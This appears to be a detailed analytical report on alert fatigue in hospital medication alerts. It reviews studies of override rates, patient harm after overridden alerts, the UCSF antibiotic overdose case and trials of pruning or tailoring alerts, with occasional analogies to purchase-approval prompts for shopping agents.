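Duke's figures leave out drug interaction and duplicate alerts, which the researchers could not time accurately. The few response times available for other drug alerts are also short. In *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, clinicians spent a median of 7 seconds on 26 alerts about drugs that were a poor match for the patient's genes.

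The median Duke clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute in total on them, so lost time alone is unlikely to cause alert fatigue. Many of the quick dismissals may have come from the busiest 5% of clinicians, who saw 41% of all the alerts. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence that people who see few alerts stop reading them.

A short dwell time is ambiguous, because a clinician may close an alert quickly out of habit or because they already know what it says. Dwell time also depends on the alert's design. Inpatient alerts that needed only one click stayed open for just over 2 seconds, while those that required a typed or selected reply stayed open for about 7. Clinicians spent longer on patient safety alerts than on other types (5.2 seconds against 2.6), which could mean they recognised the important ones, but safety alerts were also rarer and more likely to require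 a reply.

Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) varied the number and relevance of alerts separately in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*. They asked 127 university students to enter 60 drug orders in a simulated hospital system. Depending on the group, alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, and either few or many of the alerts pointed to a real error. Everyone then entered 20 more orders with the same 10 alerts, half of them relevant.

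Students who had seen few alerts kept these later ones open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups. The relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference. This appears to favour habituation over irrelevance as the explanation, but nobody told the students whether their responses were right, so they had little chance to learn which alerts to trust. The 10% group had also dealt with only about six alerts by then, compared with about 48 in the 80% group, so its longer times may partly reflect a lack of practice.

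Faster responses were no less accurate. The three groups handled between 86% and 91% of the alerts correctly, with no significant difference between them. All of the groups did better when the right answer was to override the alert, with odds of a correct response about 4.5 times as high as when it was to cancel the order. Their task was to complete a list of prescriptions, and overriding an alert let them continue. A shopper who wants an item has a similar reason to approve its purchase.

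### When the clinician has already decided

Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, studied alerts based on a patient's genes. The liver enzyme CYP2C9 clears painkillers such as ibuprofen and celecoxib. Some people inherit a less active version, so these drugs can build up and cause side effects. At Sanford Health, an American health system, an interruptive alert appears when a clinician orders one of these painkillers for such a patient. Clinicians overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts studied, which involved 978 patients from May 2020 to December 2024.

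Massmann and colleagues report that the likelihood of an override rose with each additional alert, but this is weak evidence of fatigue. The difference was small, with an average of 2.23 alerts per patient for overridden alerts and 2.01 for accepted ones, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for other factors. The study also counted alerts per patient, so a clinician who saw a patient's third alert may not have seen the first two.

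Previous use of the drugs mattered far more. The odds of an override were 39 times as high if the patient had an earlier prescription for one of these painkillers. Clinicians accepted 96.1% of alerts for patients with no earlier prescription, 70.8% if the last one was more than 409 days old, and 25.1% if it was more recent. They probably reasoned that someone who had taken the drug without trouble could take it again. If they had closed alerts automatically, they would not have distinguished so sharply between patients.

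That reasoning may not always be safe, since long-term use at high doses can cause bleeding in the stomach or gut, even in someone who tolerated the drug at first. Massmann and colleagues did not collect data on patients' health afterwards, so it is unclear whether the overrides were sound or harmful. But if clinicians had decided before the alert appeared, showing fewer alerts would not necessarily have changed their minds. An alert that explained why a patient who had tolerated the drug could still be harmed might have been more effective.

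Irrelevant warnings and accumulated exposure seem to be better-supported explanations than overload within a single visit. This matters for shopping agents because few people will face five purchase prompts in ten minutes, but users could still stop reading after a few months of prompts that were nearly always about the right item.

### The dispute over how to measure alert fatigue

Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue, but few have defined what would count as fatigue in their data. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an explicit test for whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 covered override rates, but only three covered how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

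*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) defines alert fatigue as reduced responsiveness that includes elevated override rates. Under this definition, it is circular to say that fatigue causes overrides. The review also credits Ancker and colleagues with finding a progressive shift from analytical to heuristic decisions, but that study analysed records of clicks and did not measure how clinicians reasoned.

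Asking clinicians about alert fatigue can also mislead, because someone who has given up on alerts entirely may not feel tired of them. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained that "we don’t rely on those alerts, so there’s no fatigue involved there".

An override rate can't measure fatigue, for the same reason it didn't show the difference between the two imaginary hospitals. Suppose doctors in the 1,000-order example override every false alarm. They act on 8 of the 9 true alerts in January but only 4 by December. The hospital then improves the rule and removes 99 false alarms, while the doctors' attention stays the same.

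| | January | December | December, with the improved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 207 | 207 | 108 |
| True alerts that doctors act on | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Override rate | 96.1% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Appropriate share of all responses | 99.5% | 97.6% | 95.4% |

Doctors miss five hazards, up from one, but the override rate rises by only two percentage points. After the hospital improves the rule, the rate returns almost to its January level, although doctors still miss five of the nine hazards.

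Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. They describe this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. This measure improves on the override rate because justified overrides count as appropriate responses, and because it shows whether the same clinicians have got worse.

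The choice of measure also affects the remedy. If clinicians have stopped reading alerts, removing irrelevant ones may help. But if they read an interaction alert and underestimate the danger, Ray and colleagues argue that stating its severity more clearly could help more, and that a narrower rule might miss real hazards.

False alarms also dilute their measure, the appropriate response rate, so a hospital would again do better to track only the alerts that called for action. It would need many more than nine such alerts to detect a change. The measure also depends on an early baseline. The clinicians in Ancker's study were already accepting fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so a hospital that took its baseline then could have recorded fatigue as normal.

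A company launching a shopping agent could avoid that last problem by measuring from the first week. It could run a seeded test with new users, repeat it after several months, and compare how many of the known mistakes people caught each time.

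## Patient harm after overridden alerts

Most overrides lead to no recorded injury. But researchers who review patients' charts find more injuries after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. The most detailed comparison, included in the review by Poly and colleagues, is a study of six adult intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

### Six intensive care units in Boston

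From July 2016 to April 2017, clinicians in these units saw 24,231 alerts about drug interactions, allergies, doses, kidney function and age, and overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers examined 2,448 overrides of alerts chosen partly for clinical importance, and judged 81.6% appropriate. In 1,636 cases, the patient received the drug. Reviewers who did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate then looked for an injury linked to the alert.

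Researchers found 56 adverse drug events. Four were definite, meaning that only the drug could have caused the harm. The other 52 were potential events, such as confusion in someone already severely ill, which could have had another cause. A definite injury followed about one in 400 of the overrides that reached a patient.

The study reports 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override (95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). The rates by alert type, which Poly and colleagues list, show where the two headline figures come from:

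| Alert type | Overrides studied | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 1,806 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Kidney function | 303 | 30.8 | 0 |
| Allergy | 277 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Dose | 41 | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Age | 21 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Simple average of the five rates | | 16.5 | 2.74 |

The headline rates match the simple averages of the five alert types, so 21 overrides of age alerts count as much as 1,806 overrides of interaction alerts. The gap doesn't depend on this weighting, since for interaction alerts alone the rate is still 5.7 times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. But 16.5 is a poor estimate of the risk in these units from a typical inappropriate override.

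In 36 of the 56 cases, the event was a prolonged QTc, which the researchers defined as any reading above 500 milliseconds. QTc is a measurement from a heart tracing of how long the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover. Such a high reading raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, but many patients with one feel nothing. The reviewers also considered the patient's initial QTc when they judged whether an override was appropriate. A patient who started close to 500 was presumably more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to cross the threshold regardless of the new drug's effect.

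The cause of an event can be hard to assign, as in the only life-threatening case. The patient arrived with a QTc of 535 milliseconds, already above the threshold, and was receiving quetiapine for agitation when a clinician overrode an alert about combining trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, with the HIV drug ritonavir. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers classed this as a potential event.

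The study could also have missed some harm because the researchers stopped looking when the patient left the hospital. Muscle damage from an interaction with the cholesterol drug simvastatin, for example, usually takes longer to develop than a stay in intensive care lasts.

### Why small studies settle so little

An earlier review at the same hospital found few injuries. It covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care, and most of the overrides were appropriate and harmless, according to PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017). The researchers identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides. These seven came from a much smaller sample, so dividing seven by 47,000 would not give the rate of harm.

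The same Boston group also studied alerts for unusually high doses. In *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) reviewed 1,418 overrides from the same six units and judged 159 inappropriate. Only 20 of those 159 orders reached the patient, compared with 791 of the 1,259 orders with appropriate overrides. The researchers suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers may have caught many of the errors. Because hospitals have several checks after the alert, an inappropriate override often does no harm.

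One of the 20 patients with inappropriate overrides had an adverse drug event, as did 10 of the 791 with appropriate overrides. The paper reports this as a fourfold increase in risk (5.0% against 1.3%), with a p-value below 0.001. But the one event after an inappropriate override was in a patient with a kidney injury who became confused while taking the antibiotic cefepime, and without it the rate in that group would have been zero. Fisher's exact test, the method the paper names, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for these counts, so chance could easily explain the difference. All four definite events followed appropriate overrides.

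With one event in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 5% and 1.3%, the researchers would have needed roughly 270 patients who received a drug after an inappropriate override. At the rates in this study, they would have had to review about 19,000 overrides to find that many. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that overrides are safe, and a large difference in a small study may come from one or two patients.

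Researchers can find more events by studying more dangerous alerts. Edrees, Amato and colleagues did this in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (2020, listed on PSNet), which covered inpatients and outpatients at an academic health centre from April 2016 to March 2017. Clinicians overrode 95.7% of about 16,000 alerts for high-priority interactions. They overrode 87.3% of the alerts for the most severe interactions, which the centre's previous system had blocked with hard stops.

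The researchers reviewed 564 overrides and judged 45.4% appropriate. Among the 193 overrides for the most severe interactions, they judged only one appropriate. Patients received the drugs in 423 cases, and 29 had an adverse drug event. The rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides, about twice the 4.3% after appropriate ones (p = 0.038). That is about 20 events and 9 events. If the reviewers had judged just one of those 20 overrides appropriate, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

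### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

In 2013, a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, described the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. The drug was Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the earlier warfarin example. The boy took it regularly for a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections, and he was in the hospital for a colonoscopy.

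According to Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, the error began when a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg, or one tablet. She typed 160, but the screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram, the unit of the original order, so the software multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight.

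In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter recounts a case in which a resident clicked out of an alert warning her of an overdose. The pharmacist also received an alert and clicked out of it, and a robot then filled the order.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was covering an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Levitt scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She wondered if the boy was in a research program, and gave him the pills. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he may have had little reason to object.

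The staff discovered the error when the boy complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling that left him "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

Alert fatigue probably explains the two dismissed alerts. Wachter says that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 alerts a month at the time and its pharmacists received 160,000. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) reports that colleagues had advised the resident to "just ignore the alerts". Seegert's *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports that the warnings also did not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. A doctor used to trivial warnings would have had to read this one closely to see that it was different.

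The confusion over units came before either alert, so a screen that clearly separated the two units could have prevented the overdose even if everyone ignored the warnings. Wong and colleagues found 15 apparent entry errors of a similar kind among the high-dose overrides in Boston, including extra zeros and doses mistakenly entered by weight.

Unlike the resident and the pharmacist, Levitt noticed that something was wrong, but the barcode scan reassured her, although it could only show that the tablets matched the order. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because they have become used to "it being righter than we are". Removing needless alerts might have helped the resident and the pharmacist, but it would have done little for the nurse. A payment system that checks a cart against the one a shopper approved has the same limitation, because the two can match even if the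 shopper approved the wrong item.

A single case cannot show how often dismissed alerts injure patients, and people are much more likely to investigate an override after something goes wrong. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* describes an incident at another children's hospital, where doctors missed a relevant warning among many superfluous ones and the patient had a potentially lethal drug reaction. The hospital caught the mistake in time and later turned off alerts that its staff considered unnecessary.

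### The estimated national cost

In *The national cost of adverse drug events* (2018), Slight, Seger and colleagues estimated what inappropriate overrides cost US hospitals. They extrapolated from the records of 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's, who had about 1.6 million medication orders, to the 29.7 million adult hospital discharges in the US in 2014. They took other inputs from published studies.

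Their basic model gives 78.8 million alerts in the year, of which clinicians inappropriately overrode 5.5 million. About 196,600 adverse drug events followed, at a cost of $871 million to $1.8 billion. These totals imply that:

- about 7% of alerts end in an inappropriate override
- about 3.6% of those overrides lead to an adverse drug event
- each event costs between $4,400 and $9,200

The estimate multiplies these figures together, so an error in any of them changes the total in proportion. The 7% is probably the least certain, since the share of overrides that reviewers call inappropriate varies widely. The results of Nanji and colleagues' inpatient study imply a figure of about 29%, which would raise the estimate from 196,600 events to about 825,000.

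The estimate also assumes that the override caused the event, but some patients have an adverse drug event even after an appropriate override. In Edrees's study, the rate after appropriate overrides was almost half the rate after inappropriate ones. If the same proportion of the 196,600 events would have happened anyway, overrides would have caused about 107,000, and the lower cost estimate would fall to roughly $470 million.

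The range of $871 million to $1.8 billion understates the uncertainty because it mostly reflects different estimates of the cost per event, while the number of events could plausibly be half or four times as large. The starting data also come from one teaching hospital, whose patients and alerts may differ from those elsewhere.

### What would establish causation

To show that an override caused an injury, researchers would need to know what would have happened to similar patients if the clinician had followed the alert. Patients with appropriate overrides are a poor comparison group. Reviewers often judge an override inappropriate because the patient seems likely to be harmed, so we would expect more injuries among patients with inappropriate overrides even if the override made little difference. Adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness removes only part of this problem.

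These studies also can't show that alert fatigue caused the overrides, because they did not record whether clinicians had read the alerts.

A randomized trial could test whether showing an alert prevents injuries. The software would check orders at every hospital in the trial, but show the alert only at randomly chosen hospitals and silently log it at the others. Researchers would compare injuries among all patients whose orders triggered the alert, whether it was shown or only logged. Randomizing hospitals or units would be better than randomizing patients, because a doctor who sees the alert for one patient may remember it when treating the next. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* describes a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit eventually adopts the change being tested, but at a randomly assigned time.

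Testing whether alert fatigue harms patients would require a different comparison, in which every hospital shows the same important alerts and a randomly chosen half of the hospitals also show the usual irrelevant ones. If more patients were injured at those hospitals than at the others, the irrelevant alerts would be the likely cause.

A trial to test whether alerts prevent injuries would have to be very large. Suppose an alert reduces the share of patients injured from 1% to 0.8%. A trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomized whole hospitals. This helps explain why researchers usually measure prescriptions instead.

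A shopping service could run a similar trial more easily by showing a purchase approval prompt for a random half of low-value carts and comparing how many items people in each group returned or complained about. Mistaken purchases are probably much more common than serious drug injuries, so the trial could be far smaller.

### Whether alerts improve patients' health

The evidence that alerts change prescriptions is much stronger than the evidence that they improve patients' health. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that 58 (84%) reported better prescribing. Only 11 reported on patient outcomes. Seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or a shorter hospital stay. Two found no significant effect, one found unintended consequences, and one found a rise in surgical infections. In O'Sullivan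 and colleagues' review of interaction alerts, only five of 44 studies measured clinical outcomes.

Seven out of 11 is encouraging, but the review counts studies without combining their effect sizes, and most of them did not meet its quality criteria. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomized studies accounted for seasonal changes. Prescribing also improved more often in studies with weaker designs, in 89% of the non-randomized studies compared with 62% of the randomized trials. For interaction alerts, it improved in only five of the 10 studies that allowed a separate assessment.

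Earlier reviews were less positive. A 2017 review found better prescribing in 53% of studies, but no improvement in patient outcomes in the two studies that measured them. In 2019, AHRQ PSNet wrote that medication alerts "have yet to improve clinical outcomes". That statement now looks too strong, because two of the seven favourable results in the newer review came from randomized trials, including a Dutch trial in which patients spent less time in intensive care.

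Following an alert can also harm a patient. One of the 11 studies tested an alert that was nearly a hard stop against prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert reduced how often the two drugs were prescribed together, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others had their warfarin stopped by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early.

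## Choosing which alerts to show and which to remove

Hospitals can try to regain clinicians' attention by removing alerts that rarely matter. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) tested this in a randomized trial of 9,887 patients at nine Dutch intensive care units (*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*). They limited drug interaction alerts to combinations that experts considered high-risk. These alerts led to 12% fewer high-risk combinations being given, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

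This is some of the strongest evidence for showing fewer alerts. But four of the nine units had no interaction alerts to remove, so the 12% combines the effects of adding alerts and removing them.

### How experts chose the high-risk combinations

Most Dutch hospitals take their interaction rules from the G-standard, a national drug database that originated in outpatient care. Its severity grades fit intensive care poorly. Intensive care patients take many drugs and often have impaired kidneys or livers, which makes some interactions more dangerous. But staff monitor them continuously and can often correct a fall in blood pressure or potassium before it does harm.

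*Improving medication safety in the Intensive Care by identifying relevant drug-drug interactions* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate each item separately and then discuss it. A panel of 27 hospital pharmacists and intensive care doctors rated 148 types of drug interaction to draw up a list for intensive care. A type counted as relevant if doctors should always avoid the combination or if it called for more than the usual monitoring. The panel judged 86 types relevant and 53 irrelevant, and could not agree on the other nine.

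In *Clinically relevant potential drug-drug interactions in intensive care patients*, Bakker, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2021) applied the list to the records of 103,871 admissions at 13 Dutch intensive care units. Of the 228,489 potential interactions they found, 47% were of a relevant type and 49% of an irrelevant one, so dropping the irrelevant types would remove about half of the possible alerts.

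The list records expert opinion, but there is also some evidence that high-risk combinations injure patients. *Adverse drug events caused by three high-risk drug–drug interactions* examined intensive care patients exposed to three of these combinations. Software flagged signs of a possible injury, such as a raised INR, in 1,141 patients, or 3.5% of those exposed. Researchers checked 237 of the flagged patients and confirmed that the interaction had injured 155 (65%). If that share held for everyone flagged, about 2.3% of exposed patients had an injury that the software could detect.

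### How the trial worked

The researchers thought it unethical to take alerts away from doctors who were used to them, so they chose a stepped-wedge design. According to the trial's protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, one unit would switch to the new alerts each month, in random order, until all nine had them. A version with three units would look like this:

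| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | Before | New alerts | New alerts | New alerts |
| Unit B | Before | Before | New alerts | New alerts |
| Unit C | Before | Before | Before | New alerts |

Researchers can compare Unit A before and after its switch. They can also compare it with Units B and C in month 2, when only Unit A has the new alerts. The second comparison matters because prescribing might improve everywhere during the year for unrelated reasons. Under the protocol, researchers would adjust for such trends only "if necessary", because the trial was short.

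Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 after it, a 26% reduction. The adjusted reduction is less than half as large. Units that switched late contributed more patients to the "before" group and units that switched early contributed more to the "after" group, so the raw gap probably reflects differences between units as well as the effect of the alerts.

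The reduction was also smaller than the 20% the researchers had designed the trial to detect. A senior intensive care doctor involved in the study considered a 20% reduction clinically relevant, and even the upper end of the confidence interval was 18%.

In the 13-unit study, patients received an average of one relevant combination per stay, and 38% received at least one. At that rate, a 12% reduction would avoid about one combination for every eight patients, but it would prevent far fewer injuries. If the alerts spared 12% of the patients who would otherwise have received a high-risk combination, and 2.3% of those spared would have been injured, the alerts would prevent about one injury per 1,000 patients. This estimate is rough because the 2.3% comes from three interactions and leaves out injuries that the software missed.

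Counting drug combinations may also understate the benefit. *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*, a doctoral thesis (Bakker, 2023), reports that the selected alerts also improved monitoring and shortened stays in intensive care. A doctor who prescribes a risky pair and then orders the right heart tracing may have responded well to the alert, but the combination still counts toward the trial's main outcome.

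### Adding alerts or trimming them

Five of the nine units had used interaction alerts for four to six years before the trial. There, the new system removed alerts for interactions that the panel had judged irrelevant, but kept duplicate alerts and alerts for interactions the panel had not assessed. The other four units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so their doctors began to see more alerts. Their results can show whether a short list of alerts is better than none, but not whether removing alerts helps.

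The 12% reduction is a single figure for both groups. If every unit counted equally, it could mean a 27% reduction in the four units that gained alerts and none in the five that lost some, or a 22% reduction in the five and none in the four. Telling these apart would require separate results for each group.

*The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts shown to pharmacists, includes a study that introduced alerts for eight critical drug pairs. Dispensing of those pairs fell by 31%, from 21.3 to 14.7 per 10,000 prescriptions. Something else may have contributed, since the study only compared dispensing before and after the change, but it suggests that adding a few well-chosen alerts can change what patients receive.

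Adding unselected alerts may do much less. Seven of the 13 units in the 2021 study had introduced interaction alerts between 2010 and 2017, and Bakker and colleagues saw no qualitative change in interactions afterwards. If so, the four units that started with no alerts may have benefited because they got a short, selected list rather than the usual long one. But this interpretation depends on a brief remark about seven units, with no estimate of the effect.

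The trial also gave every unit on-site training and two reports comparing its drug interactions with those of other units, which might have made doctors more careful even without alerts. The main outcome covers only high-risk combinations, so the 12% figure would not include any increase in prescriptions of the combinations whose alerts were removed. The trial therefore supports the shorter list but does not prove that the removed alerts were useless.

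### Severity grades and expert lists

A drug database's severity grade usually describes how bad an interaction could be. To decide whether an alert should interrupt the doctor, a hospital also needs to know how likely the harm is, whether there is an alternative, and whether monitoring the patient would be enough.

In the US, Phansalkar and colleagues asked expert panels to make these judgments for hospitals in general. Their 2012 paper, *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records*, lists 15 interactions, chosen from 31 candidates, that should trigger an alert in every system. Their 2013 paper lists 33 whose alerts do not need to interrupt anyone. Those 33 accounted for 36% of the interaction alerts at one institution.

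Most interactions are on neither list, often because the danger depends on the patient or on when each drug is given. A hospital has to decide for itself whether to show alerts for these, as the Dutch panel did for intensive care.

A carefully chosen list can still produce mostly needless alerts. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, studied University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, where doctors and pharmacists had re-sorted the drug interactions graded most serious in a commercial database into three levels of their own. The top level produced only 38,409 alerts for 4.2 million prescriptions over two years, and doctors overrode 88.2% of those alerts.

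Half of these alerts warned about combining two blood thinners. The experts had good reason to put this interaction at the top level, because it can cause serious bleeding. But the software did not check whether the two treatments overlapped. It compared each new order with everything prescribed within seven days before or after it, so the alert also fired when a doctor switched a patient from one blood thinner to another. Hospital pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this alert and found that the patient was on both drugs in only 88 cases (1.1%).

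The pharmacists' reviews also show why a hospital should not remove alerts based on override rate alone. Doctors overrode 92.4% of alerts about combining a factor Xa inhibitor, a common type of blood thinner, with another blood thinner. They overrode the same share of alerts about drugs that the body clears faster when the patient takes a second drug. Among the overrides they reviewed, pharmacists recommended a change after 1.1% of the first kind and 17.8% of the second. The second figure comes from only 107 reviews, but the difference is large.

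### What Brigham and Women's lost with a new system

A hospital can spend years improving its alerts and lose most of that work when it changes software. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its homegrown ordering system with a commercial one in May 2015. Wong, Wright and colleagues compared alerts in three of the hospital's intensive care units from the last three months of 2011 with those from the same months of 2015 (*Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, 2017).

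| | Homegrown system, 2011 | Commercial system, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 42,097 | 36,800 |
| Overridden alerts, all types studied | 1,030 | 5,535 |
| Overridden interaction alerts | 326 | 4,566 |
| Override rate for interaction alerts | 72.9% | 97.0% |
| Patients with at least one alert in the study | 37.1% | 90.2% |

Per order, clinicians overrode about six times as many alerts in the new system as in the old one. Going by the override rates, they accepted about 120 interaction alerts in the old system and 140 in the new one. The new system showed more than 4,000 extra interaction alerts, but clinicians accepted only about 20 more.

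Part of this increase comes from how the researchers counted alerts. The old system had three levels of interaction alert, and they counted only the middle one, because clinicians could not override the top level and the bottom level was purely informational. For the new system, they counted every interaction alert.

Comparing similar alerts avoids much of this problem. Both systems warned about combining haloperidol, ondansetron or amiodarone with other drugs that prolong the QTc. The old system showed 180 of these alerts, and clinicians accepted 54. The new system showed more than five times as many, 979, but clinicians accepted slightly fewer, 48.

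This fits the idea that extra alerts make clinicians less responsive, but other things had changed too. The old system showed alerts as the doctor entered each order. The new one showed them all together when the doctor signed, and let the doctor override several at once. Four years had also passed. The study did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate.

Wong and colleagues found no injuries in 43 cases where patients received a drug combination that the new system classified as contraindicated. This result is only mildly reassuring because it is compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 7%.

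### Why hospitals keep alerts that clinicians ignore

Vendors have a legal reason to warn too often. Kesselheim and colleagues argued in a 2011 *Health Affairs* article that vendors sharply limit how far hospitals can change alerts because they fear a lawsuit over a missing warning. A lawyer can point to a vendor's or hospital's removal of an alert if a patient is later harmed, but if the alert had stayed and a doctor had missed it among hundreds of others, the log would still contain the warning.

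Kesselheim and colleagues thought this fear was exaggerated. They concluded from product liability law that more selective warnings would not carry a high risk of litigation, and they recommended stronger regulation and guidelines that identify the most important alerts. Because their argument is based on legal principles, it is better evidence of why vendors might be cautious than of how courts would treat a particular hospital.

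Official rules also keep some alerts in place. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, asked an expert panel at the Mayo Clinic, a large American health system, about eight of its most overridden alerts. The panel attributed four of them to regulatory requirements, such as documenting a blood transfusion. Similar pressure exists for drug interaction alerts, which were not among these four. US federal rules required hospitals to turn on interaction and allergy checks, and Belgium's government has offered financial incentives for electronic records that include interaction alerts.

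Clinicians may also disagree about which alerts to remove. In a survey at Leuven, 56 doctors named the blood thinner alert the least useful and 53 named it the most useful. Only about one in ten of the invited doctors responded, but the split suggests that a vote would not resolve which alerts to remove.

There are good arguments for keeping some unpopular alerts. The Leuven pharmacists recommended a change in all 88 cases where a patient was actually taking two blood thinners, and doctors accepted every recommendation. Switching off the alert would have removed the override that prompted those reviews. Doctors in training may also need warnings about interactions that experienced doctors know well. A 2008 paper by Van der Sijs and colleagues on switching off frequently overridden alerts is subtitled "limited opportunities for doing it safely".

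Switching off a whole severity level is especially crude. In 2016, Brigham and Women's hid all "medium" interaction alerts in its new system. These alerts had made up about half of the overridden interaction alerts in the study, but they included some for significant interactions that are common in intensive care, such as quetiapine with other drugs that prolong the QTc. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to switch off alerts for individual drug pairs, which takes longer because someone has to judge each pair.

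*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) notes that the optimal number of alerts is unknown, so even a hospital willing to sort through its alerts has no clear target for how many to keep.

### Finding broken alerts and retiring them

A few alerts often account for many of the overrides. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023, leaving out drug interaction and allergy alerts. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides in the hospital setting.

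The most overridden alert reminded staff to verify the medicines a patient took before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this task, and the alert fired if a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It fired for any relevant diagnosis in the patient's history, such as depression, rather than for the reason for admission. Both alerts concern serious risks, so fixing the rules that trigger them makes more sense than deleting them.

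An alert can also become a nuisance even if its rule stays the same. Overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023. Staff found no error in the alert's logic, but the clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time. A chart of weekly overrides would have shown the rise quickly, while an annual review could have missed it for months.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center turned the review of old alerts into a competition called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of about three months each in 2020. Volunteers, most of them clinicians trained in building alerts, each picked one or more alerts to investigate. For each alert, they read the rule, looked at who received it and how often anyone accepted it, checked the medical evidence, and read the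 comments clinicians had typed when overriding it. The winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and a gift card.

To help volunteers choose, the organisers gave each group of related alerts a burden score: the number of times the alerts fired plus 10 times the number of interruptive alerts that clinicians overrode. The flu vaccine alerts fired 39,740 times, and clinicians overrode 6,681 interruptive ones, for a score of 106,550. The weight of 10 is a judgment, but it reflects the fact that an ignored window takes more attention than an ignored line of text.

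Volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off 10 and left 32 alone. These changes removed 71,227 of the original 488,425 weekly firings, or 14.6%. McCoy and colleagues report a 15.43% reduction because they added the percentages from the two rounds.

One unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 57% (40,813) of the firings removed. A primary care doctor with no certification in building alerts found it. The other changes reduced firings by only about 6%, so a hospital that has already removed its worst alerts should expect less from a similar programme. More than nine in ten of Vanderbilt's firings didn't interrupt anyone, so fewer firings may not mean many fewer interruptions. The study did not measure whether clinicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts or whether patients were safer.

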